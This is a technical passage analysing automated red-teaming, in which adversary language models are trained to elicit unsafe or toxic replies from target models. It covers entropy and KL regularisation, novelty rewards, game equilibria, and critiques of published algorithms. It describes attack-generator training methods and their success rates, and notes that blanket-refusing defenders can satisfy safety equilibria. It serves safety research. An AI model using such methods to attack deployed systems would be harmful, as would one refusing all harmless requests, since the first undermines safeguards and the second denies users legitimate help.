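A simplified training rule makes the relationship exact. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every prompt by exp(ε · s(x)), where ε is a small learning rate and s(x) is the prompt's score, and then rescales. After k steps with the same stored distribution, the result is

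q_t(x) ∝ q_{t−1}(x)^(1 − γkε) · exp(kε · a(x))

This is the earlier update with kε in place of 1/η. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, even if the objective doesn't contain one. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, refreshing every 50 steps reproduces the column for η = 0.2, and refreshing every 250 steps reproduces the unstable column for η = 0.04. The stability limit is 200 steps between refreshes. A real language model doesn't follow this rule exactly, because its prompts share parameters and its gradients come from samples, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

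Zheng and colleagues train the adversary for 400 steps at a time, alternating with 200 steps for the defender. If they had used the cross-entropy bonus with one refresh per phase, the two bonuses would have had plenty of time to diverge. The reward they implemented also differs usefully in that it compares each prompt with all previously generated prompts. If an adversary alternated between A and B, neither would be novel after two rounds.

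### The signs in the published algorithm

The algorithm that Zheng and colleagues analyse with the cross-entropy bonus is their Algorithm 3. Its printed update for the adversary does something quite different from what they intend, and the peer-reviewed version of 2025 keeps the signs of the 2024 version. With V(x) for the expected quality of the target's answer to x, which the adversary tries to make low, the 2025 update chooses q to minimise

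Σ q(x) · [V(x) − η · log q_{t−1}(x)] − η · KL(q, q_{t−1})

Both terms with η have the wrong sign. The adversary minimises this expression, so a positive surprise term discourages novel prompts, and a negative KL term rewards abrupt change. The surrounding text describes the opposite of both effects.

Because the two terms have the same weight, the mistakes combine neatly. Writing out the divergence cancels every appearance of q_{t−1} and leaves

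Σ q(x) · V(x) + η · H(q)

As printed, the algorithm minimises answer quality plus entropy. A point mass on the prompt with the worst answer minimises both, so the update collapses to a single prompt in the first round, which the bonus was meant to prevent.

Correcting both signs gives

Σ q(x) · V(x) − η · H(q)

which is exactly the objective that the paper states. No long-run argument is needed in this case, because γ equals η and the adversary reaches the entropy solution within one round, whatever it wrote before. The conclusion that the paper leaves underived is therefore true for the corrected 2025 algorithm, and true round by round.

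Correcting only one sign isn't enough. If the KL term becomes a penalty but the bonus stays as printed, the update is q_t(x) ∝ q_{t−1}(x)² · exp(−V(x)/η). Squaring the old distribution every round magnifies any difference in probability. Starting from uniform with η = 0.1, A would be about 1,100 times as likely as B after three rounds.

The proof in the appendix has related mistakes. It calls the objective concave in the adversary's distribution, although subtracting entropy makes it convex, and it gives the slope of the entropy term the wrong sign. Both lines become correct if V is read as a reward that the adversary maximises, which suggests that the proof switches viewpoint partway through. The printed solution for the update also omits a factor of q_{t−1}, although the cited lemma includes it. Without that factor, the exponent on the previous distribution is −γ/η, and any settled state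 has temperature γ + η instead of γ.

Sharing one weight between bonus and penalty also creates a problem in the convergence theorem, which sets η to the order of the square root of the number of rounds. This suits a KL penalty, since more rounds allow smaller steps. But in the 2025 version η is also the entropy weight, which defines the objective and should not depend on how long training lasts. At η = 100, the four example prompts would have nearly equal probabilities. Keeping γ fixed and letting only the KL weight grow avoids the problem.

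### A generator that chases what its last version made unlikely

The same pattern appeared earlier in research on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce realistic data, such as images, while a second network, the critic, learns to tell generated data from real data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of a Sampler Based on an Unnormalized Distribution*, point out that an ideal critic scores each sample x by

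log p(x) − log q_{n−1}(x)

where p is the distribution of real data and q_{n−1} is the generator's distribution after its previous update. This is the cross-entropy score with log p(x) as the attack reward and γ = 1.

According to Li and colleagues, the generator favours the subset of the data that is likely under p and was unlikely under the generator's own last version. That subset changes from one update to the next, so the generator keeps moving around the real data without covering them. In the worst case, the subset shrinks to a single sample. This description fits both the alternation between A and B and the collapse within each round.

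Their remedy is to add the entropy of the current generator, with weight β, at every update. Applied to the adversary without a KL penalty, this gives

q_t(x) ∝ q_{t−1}(x)^(−γ/β) · exp(a(x)/β)

which has the same form as the formula with the missing factor in Zheng and colleagues' proof. Each round multiplies the error by −γ/β, so the process settles only if β is greater than γ. It settles on a flatter distribution than before, with temperature γ + β, because the adversary now collects two rewards for variety. In the example with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probabilities end up at about 0.43, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.04. Added entropy therefore prevents a single-prompt round at any positive weight, but it needs twice the weight of a KL penalty to prevent growing swings, and it spends more of the output on D.

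The probability of a GAN generator's samples usually can't be computed, so Li and colleagues need a substitute for the entropy. When they know p up to a constant, they suggest the cross-entropy of the generator with respect to p. This term is linear in the generator's distribution, so it adds no curvature, and a fully optimised update would still collapse to one sample. They argue that the term spreads samples out, but their argument uses the current generator's distribution where the critic supplies the previous generator's distribution. Zheng and colleagues make the same substitution.

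The other replacement does penalise collapse. A GAN's generator turns random noise into data, and an additional network is trained to recover the noise from each sample. If all noise leads to the same sample, the network can't recover it and the generator is penalised. A language-model adversary doesn't need the additional network because the probability it assigns to any prompt can be computed directly.

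### Computing the bonus from all past rounds

An alternative to penalising movement is to base the bonus on a longer history. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* computes its reward from the mixture of all policies trained so far and returns the whole mixture at the end. To use the mixture, an agent picks one of the stored policies at random and follows it from start to finish.

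In a variant of the four-prompt example, every round has an equal share of the mixture, γ = 0.1, and the mixture starts with one uniform round. Each new adversary writes only the prompt with the highest a(x) − γ log m(x), where m is the mixture so far. The first ten choices are A, B, A, C, A, A, B, A, A, B. After 20 rounds, the adversaries have chosen A 13 times, B 5 times and C twice. These shares of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 are close to the entropy solution of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, although each adversary wrote just one prompt.

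The generator moves on to C because A and B both stay familiar once it has used them. When the bonus compares only with the previous round, one round on B makes A count as new again.

A formula that De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, use for agents that explore in parallel explains how narrow members can form a broad mixture. For m equally weighted distributions q_1 to q_m with average q̄,

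H(q̄) = average of H(q_i) + average of KL(q_i, q̄)

The first term measures the variety within each member, and the second measures the difference between members. In the example, each of the 20 adversaries has zero entropy, so the mixture's entropy of 0.857 comes entirely from the second term. De Paola and colleagues note that members with no overlap add log m to the average entropy.

The formula also applies to an adversary that alternates between A and B. Each round has an entropy of only 0.024, including the small contribution of the floor, but the distribution averaged over many rounds has an entropy of 0.708. Whether such an adversary counts as collapsed thus depends on whether the tester saves the prompts from every round, which gives two findings, or keeps only the final model, which gives one.

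Zheng and colleagues prove convergence for the average of the adversaries from all rounds, but their experiments use only the last one. They explain that averages are common in convergence proofs and that the final model is more convenient in practice. However, a guarantee for the average doesn't carry over to the last adversary. The corrected update solves this problem against a fixed target, because with a strong enough KL penalty the last adversary itself approaches the entropy solution. The analysis is more complicated when the defender also learns.

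The guarantee in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* likewise covers only the mixture. To keep rewards finite, the paper adds a small constant σ to each probability before taking the logarithm, which limits the bonus much as a floor does. For four states, the theorem guarantees an entropy within 0.1 of the maximum after about 790,000 rounds, and this number rises roughly in proportion to the number of states. The 20-round example suggests that the bound is very pessimistic, at least for small problems. Still, any result that scales with the number of possible prompts is of little use for text, because that number is so large.

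### Why sampling can make collapse permanent

Exact optimisation moves the adversary from A to B as soon as B has the higher score. An adversary that learns from samples has to write B before it can learn anything about it. The standard policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, averages

(reward of x) · ∇log q(x)

over the prompts in a batch. A prompt that isn't in the batch contributes nothing, however large its bonus would have been.

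Suppose the adversary trains for 400 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 25,600 in all. If B has a probability of 0.001, it will appear about 26 times, which may be enough for the adversary to switch to it. If B's probability has fallen to one in a million, it has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing at all, and the adversary will most likely stay on A. So a real run can repeat one prompt where the exact analysis predicts cycling. A minimum token probability of the kind Zheng and colleagues suggest makes this worse if the sampler enforces it by discarding unlikely tokens, because the adversary can never sample the discarded prompts again.

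Bose, Ling and Cao (2018), in *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation*, analyse this trap in a related system. Their main model learns representations of words or facts by telling correct examples from incorrect ones, and a generator learns to pick incorrect examples that are hard for the model. If the generator collapses to a few favourites, the main model soon learns to reject them. The generator then cannot discover harder ones, because it never samples anything else. Bose, Ling and Cao expect the system to settle at this point instead of oscillating as an ordinary GAN would. The generator stops adapting and becomes a fixed sampler, which supplies some of the incorrect examples that the main model continues to learn from.

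A common technique for reducing noise can remove even the remaining signal. Bose and colleagues subtract the reward of the generator's most likely choice from each sample's reward. If every sample is that choice, the difference is always zero and the generator stops changing.

Bose and colleagues also consider training the generator on the fixed sampler's examples, which would expose it to new candidates. To keep the gradient unbiased, they have to weight each example by the generator's probability of choosing it divided by the sampler's. For a collapsed generator that weight is almost zero, so the examples have almost no effect. They conclude that these examples can supplement entropy regularisation but can't replace it.

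Their regulariser acts only when variety falls too low. It adds a penalty of

max(0, log k − H(q))

where log k is the entropy of an even spread over k choices. With k = 10, the penalty begins when the entropy drops below 2.30 and is zero above that. This avoids one weakness of an ordinary entropy bonus, which keeps rewarding additional randomness even when the output is already varied. In their experiments on fine-tuning word representations, the authors found that controlling entropy was critical, since the generator otherwise collapsed to its favourite example.

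The method is harder to apply to whole prompts. Bose and colleagues' generator chooses from a finite list, so they can calculate its entropy exactly, including the contribution of items it didn't sample. Nobody can sum over all possible prompts, and an entropy estimate based on a batch of identical prompts again gives no indication of how to change the generator. Next-token entropy is easier to use because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. But the gradient towards a token becomes very small when its probability does, so an entropy bonus is much better at preventing collapse than at reversing it.

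An adversary whose output has stopped changing may therefore have settled at the entropy solution or be stuck. At the entropy solution, a(x) − γ log q(x) is the same for every prompt. If the adversary is stuck, this quantity is much higher for some prompts the adversary doesn't write. A tester could check by resending prompts from earlier rounds to the target and computing their probabilities under the current adversary.

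## When the target learns too: why the equilibrium can be one prompt

When the defender learns too, the adversary has a reason to keep changing prompts, because it gets no more reward from a prompt once the defender has learned to answer it. In the game that Zheng and colleagues analyse, the adversary can still settle permanently on one prompt.

### The game and its equilibrium

The adversary chooses a distribution q over prompts. The defender chooses, for each prompt x, a distribution over answers. A reward model scores the quality of every answer, and each prompt also has a diversity score D(x). The players compete over one number:

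J = Σ q(x) · [V(x) − D(x)]

where V(x) is the average quality of the defender's answers to x. The defender tries to raise J and the adversary tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Zheng and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, the most the defender could gain by switching plus the most the adversary could gain by switching. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium.

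Their defender can improve its answer to one prompt without affecting its answer to any other. Ignoring D for the moment, let v(x) be the score of the best possible answer to x. Against a given adversary, the best defender achieves Σ q(x) · v(x). This is again a weighted average of fixed numbers, so the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the prompt with the lowest v(x).

Suppose there are two prompts, each with a good answer and a poor one.

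| Prompt | Score of the good answer | Score of the poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the adversary writes B with probability b, the defender can average 0.6 + 0.3b, so the adversary sets b to zero. The defender always gives A the good answer. This is an equilibrium as long as the defender averages at least 0.6 on B, since otherwise the adversary would switch to B. The defender can therefore give B the poor answer up to 43% of the time. Training at the equilibrium doesn't correct this, because every prompt is a copy of A, which the defender already answers as well as possible.

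The adversary has found the hardest prompt, A, but it hasn't found a fault, because the defender has no room to improve there. On B, the defender may fall 0.3 short of what it could achieve.

If several prompts tie for the lowest v(x), each one alone is an equilibrium strategy for the adversary, and so is any mixture of them. Such ties are likely when the reward model scores only safety, because a refusal is then a perfect answer to every prompt.

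Zheng and colleagues' theoretical defender avoids the problem with B by assumption. In the defender's update, a prompt's probability multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty, so it cancels, and the defender improves on every prompt at the same pace, however rarely the adversary writes it. A real defender learns from sampled prompts, so it learns nothing about B from an adversary that writes only A. The theory therefore leaves out the main reason for wanting a varied adversary.

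### A fixed diversity score only moves the point

Zheng and colleagues claim that the diversity term "prevents the adversarial agent from converging to a point distribution" at the equilibrium of this game. That doesn't follow from the game as they define it. D(x) depends only on the prompt, so the adversary now minimises a weighted average of v(x) − D(x), which is still linear in q. If D is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, then v(x) − D(x) is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the adversary writes only B.

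The diversity reward in their experiments can push the adversary towards other prompts, because it compares each prompt with all earlier ones. But this makes the payoffs change from round to round, and Theorem 3.2, their convergence theorem for this game, assumes fixed payoffs.

With an entropy term, the adversary must spread its probability over both prompts. By the softmax formula, its equilibrium distribution is proportional to exp(−v(x)/γ), and at γ = 0.1 it writes A about 95% of the time and B about 5%. Because B now appears, every poor answer to it lowers the defender's expected payoff, so at equilibrium the defender must give the good answer to both prompts.

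### What keeps every option in play

Juneja and colleagues rule out collapse using the earlier result that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero. This result also applies to games, because it holds against any fixed opponent and therefore at equilibrium.

The result assumes that rewards are bounded, that the generator can represent any distribution over a finite set of options, and that it reaches its exact optimum. For the KL penalty, the reference model must also stay fixed and give every option nonzero probability. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an equilibrium among distributions may not correspond to any setting of a network's weights, and that training may not find it.

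Even when the assumptions hold, the guaranteed probability can be too small to matter, as in the earlier four-prompt example with γ = 0.01.

### When a better answer to one prompt costs another

The argument for a single prompt depends on the defender being able to treat every prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so learning to refuse one request may make it refuse similar ones. In that case, the equilibrium can require a mixture of prompts even without an entropy bonus.

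*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that the defender earns for avoiding harmful output, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The adversary's reward is the exact opposite. In a small example with equal weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the defender's scores are as follows.

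| Prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the defender can't tell the harmful request from the look-alike and refuses both with the same probability p. If the adversary writes only the harmful request, the defender learns to refuse both. The adversary then does better with the look-alike, so it switches, and the defender learns to answer both. The adversary then goes back to the harmful request, so no point mass on a single prompt is stable.

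At equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent between its two options. The harmful request scores p and the look-alike scores 1 − p/2, which are equal when p = 2/3. If the adversary writes the harmful request with probability h, refusing earns h + 0.5(1 − h) and answering earns 1 − h, which are equal when h = 1/3. The adversary therefore writes the harmful request a third of the time and the look-alike two thirds of the time, even though it gets no reward for variety.

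Limited capacity has the same effect. If a defender can learn to handle only c of N equally harmful prompts, it can learn the ones the adversary uses most. The adversary therefore does best by using all N equally often, and succeeds with probability 1 − c/N. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) analyses a more elaborate game, in which attacks combine several skills and the defender has a limited budget. Without transfer between skills, the equilibrium value depends on capacity and the number of combinations in the same way.

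Large models probably fall between the two cases, because they can distinguish many prompts, but not perfectly. The learning defender might therefore keep the adversary using a variety of prompts that compete for the defender's capacity, but give it no reason to include prompts that the defender can handle separately.

### What the convergence theorems say about the last adversary

By Theorem 3.2, the adversary's and defender's average strategies over all T rounds have a Nash gap of at most a constant divided by √T. The theorem assumes exact optimisation in every round, a uniform start and suitably chosen KL weights. Theorem A.4 gives the same rate for the version with the cross-entropy bonus and the entropy objective, but also assumes a probability floor U.

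The reasoning uses regret, which is how much better a player would have done in hindsight with one fixed strategy. With KL-penalised updates, each player's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks. In a zero-sum game, the two players' average regrets together limit the Nash gap of their averaged strategies, so that gap shrinks too.

Zheng and colleagues impose the floor only on prompts with positive probability, a condition that a point mass satisfies. But their proof works only if the bonus is finite for every possible prompt, so the floor has to apply to all of them. With N prompts, the floor can't exceed 1/N. For 20-token prompts and the vocabulary of 150,000 used earlier, log(1/U) is then at least 238. At γ = 0.1, the bound in the proof guarantees that the adversary's part of the gap is below 0.1 only after about 29 million rounds,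 compared with about 48,000 without the bonus. Actual convergence could be much faster.

The average can also look much more varied than the last adversary, which is the one researchers normally keep. This happens in the example with prompts A and B when there is no entropy bonus and the defender already answers both well. After 100 rounds with a KL weight of 10, the last adversary writes B about 5% of the time, while the average over all rounds writes it 21% of the time. After 10,000 rounds with a KL weight of 100, the average still writes B 2% of the time, but the last adversary writes it about once in ten trillion prompts. Both approach the same point mass, but the average does so more slowly because it includes the early rounds.

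When improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another, the final adversary in training may not approach the equilibrium. The next table shows training on the harmful request and its look-alike from a uniform start, with a KL weight of 1 for both players and no novelty bonus.

| Round | Share of harmful requests | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
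| 26 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average of rounds 1 to 26 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The averages are already close to the equilibrium, but the adversary swings between writing almost only look-alikes and writing mostly harmful requests. Smaller steps slow these swings but don't remove them.

A cross-entropy bonus can damp the swings if the KL penalty is strong enough. In a linear approximation of the updates near the equilibrium, with γ = 0.1 and the same KL weight η for both players, the swings die out if η is above about 1.02. Against a fixed target, η only had to exceed γ/2, or 0.05. Reducing γ lowered that threshold, but here reducing γ to 0.01 raises the threshold to about 11, because less of the adversary's motion is damped in each round. These thresholds apply only to this example, but they suggest that weights that work against a fixed target may fail once the defender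 trains too.

Juneja and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee, that the strategies themselves converge to a unique equilibrium when both players have entropy bonuses and KL penalties and the optimiser corrects each step using the previous gradient. Their proof infers this from the curvature of each player's own objective. That is enough when the players' rewards are exact opposites, because the terms describing their interaction cancel. In their game the rewards aren't exact opposites, so the curvature would have to outweigh the remaining interaction terms, which is doubtful with regularisation weights of 0.01.

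As a more practical safeguard, they take half of the reward model's training examples from the errors of both current and past generators, to prevent forgetting. This trains the reward model against something closer to the average opponent, even if the latest generator's output has narrowed.

### One model in both roles

Some systems train a single model as both adversary and defender. Liu and colleagues train a model this way and prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at equilibrium the adversary has no prompt that gives the defender a negative score.

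A defender that refuses everything also satisfies this guarantee. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), from King's College London, Oxford and elsewhere, shows that the equilibria range from always refusing to an ideal defender that is safe and as helpful as possible. In both cases the adversary writes only prompts whose best safe answer scores zero. These prompts can't distinguish the two defenders, just as an adversary that writes only A can't reveal poor answers to B. A follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), proposes changing the objective to choose the defender with the best worst-case helpfulness among those that never fail on safety.

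*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, under which the defender must give the best response to every prompt, including those the adversary never writes. This excludes blanket refusal wherever a useful answer would score higher. The defender still needs harmless prompts to train on, which the definition doesn't supply. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender also trains on harmless requests and earns a reward for helping with them. La Malfa and colleagues start half of their adversary's prompts from harmless requests. Their comparison models, trained by Liu and colleagues' shared-model method, still complied with 89% to 97% of the harmless prompts in a standard test, about two to three percentage points less than before training. These runs therefore did not reach the possible equilibrium in which the defender always refuses.

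La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a shared model drifts towards what they call self-consistency. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack prompt less likely, so the model avoids prompts it already handles. When an attack succeeds, the update reinforces the prompt while suppressing the weakness it exploited. Both changes act on the same parameters, so the authors expect them to interfere and leave the model mediocre at both attack and defence.

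The derivation shows that interference is possible, but not that training must end that way. Any adversary should abandon prompts that fail, whether or not it shares a model with the target. The derivation also treats the shared model as one policy, although in practice the model receives different instructions for each role and could learn to behave differently in each.

The experiments give the claim more support. La Malfa and colleagues froze the base model and trained a separate small set of additional weights for each role. Against the untrained base model, the separate adversaries succeeded in 35% of 100 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model and 24% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 18% and 9% for the shared-model adversaries. The separate adversaries' prompts also overlapped less in wording at all three model sizes tested, but their similarity in meaning was about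 the same. Sharing a model therefore seems to reduce the adversary's success rate more clearly than it reduces the variety of meaning in its prompts.

The comparison also changed more than whether the roles were separate, because the shared models updated all their weights. An experiment with one shared set of additional weights would distinguish between the two explanations. Separating the roles didn't reliably prevent collapse either, since some of the separate runs became unstable and produced strings of exclamation marks.

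*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) takes a more favourable view of shared models, arguing that opposing rewards stabilise self-play and prevent degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once. Opposing rewards do prevent that kind of cooperation, because one role's gain is the other's loss. But they still allow a defender that always refuses or an adversary that writes a single prompt, since both can be equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game.

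## Experiments with novelty bonuses in trained prompt generators

Four sets of experiments with real language models can be partly compared with the theory. Perez et al. trained adversaries without a novelty reward. Hong et al. and Zheng et al. rewarded prompts for differing from all earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) compared the meaning of each prompt only with the earlier prompts most similar to it.

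| Experiments | Novelty reward compares a prompt with | KL penalty towards | Entropy bonus in the stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Nothing | The adversary's starting model | No |
| Hong and colleagues | All earlier prompts | A pre-trained model | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | All earlier prompts | The previous round's adversary | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | The 16 earlier prompts closest in meaning, and all earlier prompts for wording | A pre-trained model | Yes |

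Unlike the cross-entropy bonus, the novelty rewards in the table use the whole history, so a prompt doesn't become novel again after being absent for one round.

### Repetition under a weakening KL penalty

Perez and colleagues first trained their adversary to imitate questions that had drawn offensive replies, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The loss weighted the KL penalty by α and the attack reward by 1 − α.

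| Questions from | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary before reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much texts from the same source repeat each other's phrases. It adapts BLEU, which scores a machine translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU compares the texts with each other, and a higher score means more repetition. Perez and colleagues compared each question with a sample of 1,000 others and took the highest score.

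Most of the loss of diversity occurs between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35, where the share of distinct sequences falls by almost half. The softmax formula may explain why such a small change has such a large effect. The attack reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. At the optimum, with a KL penalty on whole questions, each question's starting probability would be multiplied by (1 − r)^(−(1 − α)/α). Compared with a question at r = 0.5, one at r = 0.99 would gain a factor of about 350 at α = 0.4, 1,400 at α = 0.35 and 9,200 at α = 0.3. The real runs probably stopped short of that optimum, but these factors show how sensitive the balance can be to α.

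The table may also understate the collapse, because Perez and colleagues sampled until they had enough unique questions, which removed exact duplicates before they measured variety. An adversary that wrote one question 90% of the time would have contributed that question only once.

The KL penalty preserves the variety of the starting model, which had learned from known failures. It does not reward the adversary for finding new kinds of failure, and it penalises moving far from the old ones.

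### Rewarding difference from every earlier prompt

Hong and colleagues add a reward for looking elsewhere. Their adversary receives a piece of text z and writes a prompt x in response. Its objective is the average of

a(x) − β · log( q(x|z) / p(x|z) ) − λ_E · log q(x|z) + λ_B · B_words(x) + λ_C · B_meaning(x)

where p is the pre-trained model. The first two terms are the attack reward and the KL penalty, with β = 0.001. The third is an entropy bonus with weight 0.01. The last two are novelty rewards, each with weight 1.

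B_words is the negative of Self-BLEU, with all prompts from earlier in training as the references. B_meaning is the negative of the new prompt's cosine similarity to earlier prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), so that prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The printed formula sums this similarity over the whole history, which would make the penalty grow throughout training. The paper's remark that the novelty rewards have the same range as the attack reward suggests that the implementation takes an average.

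In the first experiment, the adversary received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. The target then continued the text, and a classifier scored the continuation for toxicity. The adversary and target were both versions of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Over three runs per method, the adversary with novelty rewards elicited about as many toxic responses as one trained on attack reward and a KL penalty. Its prompts also varied more in both wording and meaning.

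The novelty rewards also raised the success rate against two targets trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration is more useful in this setting because effective prompts are harder to find. In their examples from Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter target, seven of the nine prompts from the adversary without novelty rewards ask the same question. They also tested a method by Casper and colleagues that rewards variety in the target's answers, and eight of its nine example prompts are nearly identical. A target can give many different answers to one question, so the adversary can get this reward while repeating the same question.

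### What the tests of entropy and temperature covered

Hong and colleagues conclude that randomness alone is a poor substitute for novelty. They base this on three comparisons in the film-review setting.

The first experiment varied the KL weight around 0.001. Larger weights made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no weight matched the full method on both variety and effectiveness. The second experiment trained adversaries at higher sampling temperatures, which flatten the model's next-token probabilities. Variety rose, but even an adversary trained at temperature 2.0 produced less varied prompts than the full method at 0.7.

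In theory, temperature should have a limited effect. A model sampled at temperature 2.0 can produce the same distribution as one sampled at 0.7 if its logits are about 2.9 times as large. Training on attack reward pushes the logits to grow, because the best distribution is still a point mass. A higher temperature therefore makes the adversary more random at first and may slow the collapse, but doesn't prevent it.

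The third comparison tested the effect of adding or removing each novelty reward and the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved the success rate and the variety of meaning, but left the variety of wording unchanged. The word-overlap reward increased both kinds of variety, and using all three terms together produced the most variety.

The entropy result is less general than it sounds, because the ablation apparently used the default weight of 0.01. At that weight, doubling a prompt's probability reduces its bonus by only 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.007. This weight and the KL penalty together give a temperature of 0.011 in the softmax formula. If two prompts were equally likely under the pre-trained model and differed by 0.1 in attack reward, the better one would be nearly 9,000 times as likely at the optimum, so a bonus this weak could hardly keep both in use.

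Hong and colleagues varied the entropy weight only with the novelty rewards switched on, so their comparison doesn't show how an entropy weight of, say, 0.1 would perform without them. Weights below 1 gave similar results, while a weight of 1 considerably reduced the success rate. This fits the theory, since at that weight the attack reward can make the most toxic prompt only about 2.7 times as likely as a harmless one.

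The two kinds of reward also measure variety over different things. The entropy bonus uses q(x|z), the probability of a prompt given a particular input, while the novelty rewards compare prompts across all inputs. The total entropy of the output is

H(x) = average of H(x|z) + I(x, z)

where I(x, z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the prompt depends on the input. Suppose one adversary receives 1,000 equally common inputs and always answers each with its own distinct prompt. Its total entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9, but it earns no entropy bonus because each prompt is certain once the input is known. Another adversary ignores the input and picks evenly from ten stock prompts. Its total entropy is only 2.3, but it earns the larger bonus. A novelty reward would favour the first adversary. So the weak result for entropy may partly reflect a bonus that leaves out much of the variety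 a tester cares about.

### Variety over a whole run and in the final adversary

Hong and colleagues calculate success and diversity from all the prompts generated during training, 100,000 of them in the film-review setting. For diversity, they take the prompts that exceed a toxicity threshold and average the scores of 100 random subsets of 100 prompts each. This method suits a tester who saves every prompt, but it doesn't show whether the adversary was still generating varied prompts when training ended.

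An adversary that wrote one prompt for a while and then moved to another could score well on this measure, much as 20 single-prompt adversaries formed a varied mixture in the earlier example. The experiment therefore shows that long-memory rewards make the collection more varied, but not whether the adversary writes varied prompts at any one point in training.

The classifier's apparent mistakes are another reason for caution. Hong and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to avoid harmful answers, and found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier labelled toxic. The four examples in the paper's main text are odd but hardly toxic. In one, which the classifier rated 88% likely to be toxic, the target politely explains that a question about a cook makes no sense. A novelty reward can lead an adversary to a variety of classifier mistakes as easily as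 to a variety of faults in the target.

### Why a long history can stop giving a signal

Zhao and colleagues identify a weakness in comparing a prompt's meaning with the average meaning of all previous prompts. As the history grows, each new prompt changes that average less, so the adversary can repeat an unusual prompt many times before its novelty reward falls noticeably.

With embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between x and n earlier prompts is

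(1/n) · Σ φ(x) · φ(x_i) = φ(x) · m

where φ(x) is the embedding of x and m is the mean of the earlier embeddings. The reward depends on the history only through m, and one more prompt moves m by at most 2/(n + 1). Between updates, the reward for each prompt is a fixed number, as it is under the cross-entropy bonus. The objective is again linear in the adversary's distribution, and without other terms its maximum is a single prompt, the one that points furthest away from m.

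Suppose the history contains 10,000 prompts and an unusual prompt U has an average similarity of −0.2 to them. Another prompt, V, has an average similarity of 0 to the history and is unrelated to U. U's total similarity starts at −2,000, and each repetition of U adds 1. The adversary can therefore write U 2,000 times before V becomes equally novel. With a history of 50,000 prompts, it can write U 10,000 times.

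Because it uses a logarithm, a probability-based bonus responds much sooner to a repeated prompt than a penalty on average similarity does. If all distinct prompts were unrelated, the average similarity of x to the history would equal m(x), the share of the history that consists of x. If that share rose from 0.1% to 1%, a similarity penalty with weight 1 would lower the prompt's reward by 0.009, while a bonus of −γ log m(x) with γ = 0.1 would fall by 0.23.

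Penalising average similarity can still produce variety when there are few prompts. Suppose the four prompts in the earlier example, with attack rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, are unrelated, and the adversary always writes the one with the highest a(x) minus its share of the history. The shares approach 0.433 for A, 0.333 for B, 0.233 for C and zero for D, because A, B and C then have equal scores. But with thousands of effective prompts, each prompt's share is typically so small that differences in attack reward easily outweigh it.

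The word-overlap reward in Hong and colleagues' method suffers less from this problem. BLEU uses the best match for each word sequence instead of averaging over all earlier prompts, so a single earlier copy counts fully. That probably kept their adversary from repeating itself exactly, though a paraphrase that shared few phrases with earlier prompts could still count as novel. Zhao and colleagues plotted the average embeddings of prompts during training and found that those from Hong and colleagues' method moved mainly in one direction. An adversary that keeps moving away from the mean of its earlier prompts could produce this pattern.

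### Comparing only with the nearest earlier prompts

*DiveR-CT* addresses this by averaging the similarity over only the 16 earlier prompts closest in meaning to the new one. After 16 repetitions of U, all 16 neighbours are copies of it, so U receives the worst possible reward however long the history is. *DiveR-CT* also updates the history at every training step, which avoids the long gaps between updates that make the cross-entropy bonus unstable.

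Zhao and colleagues also treat the attack reward as a constraint. They set a threshold for the average unsafe score and maximise the other rewards subject to reaching it. The weight on the attack reward rises while the average is below the threshold and falls while it is above. They keep the entropy bonus and KL penalty at the weights that Hong and colleagues used.

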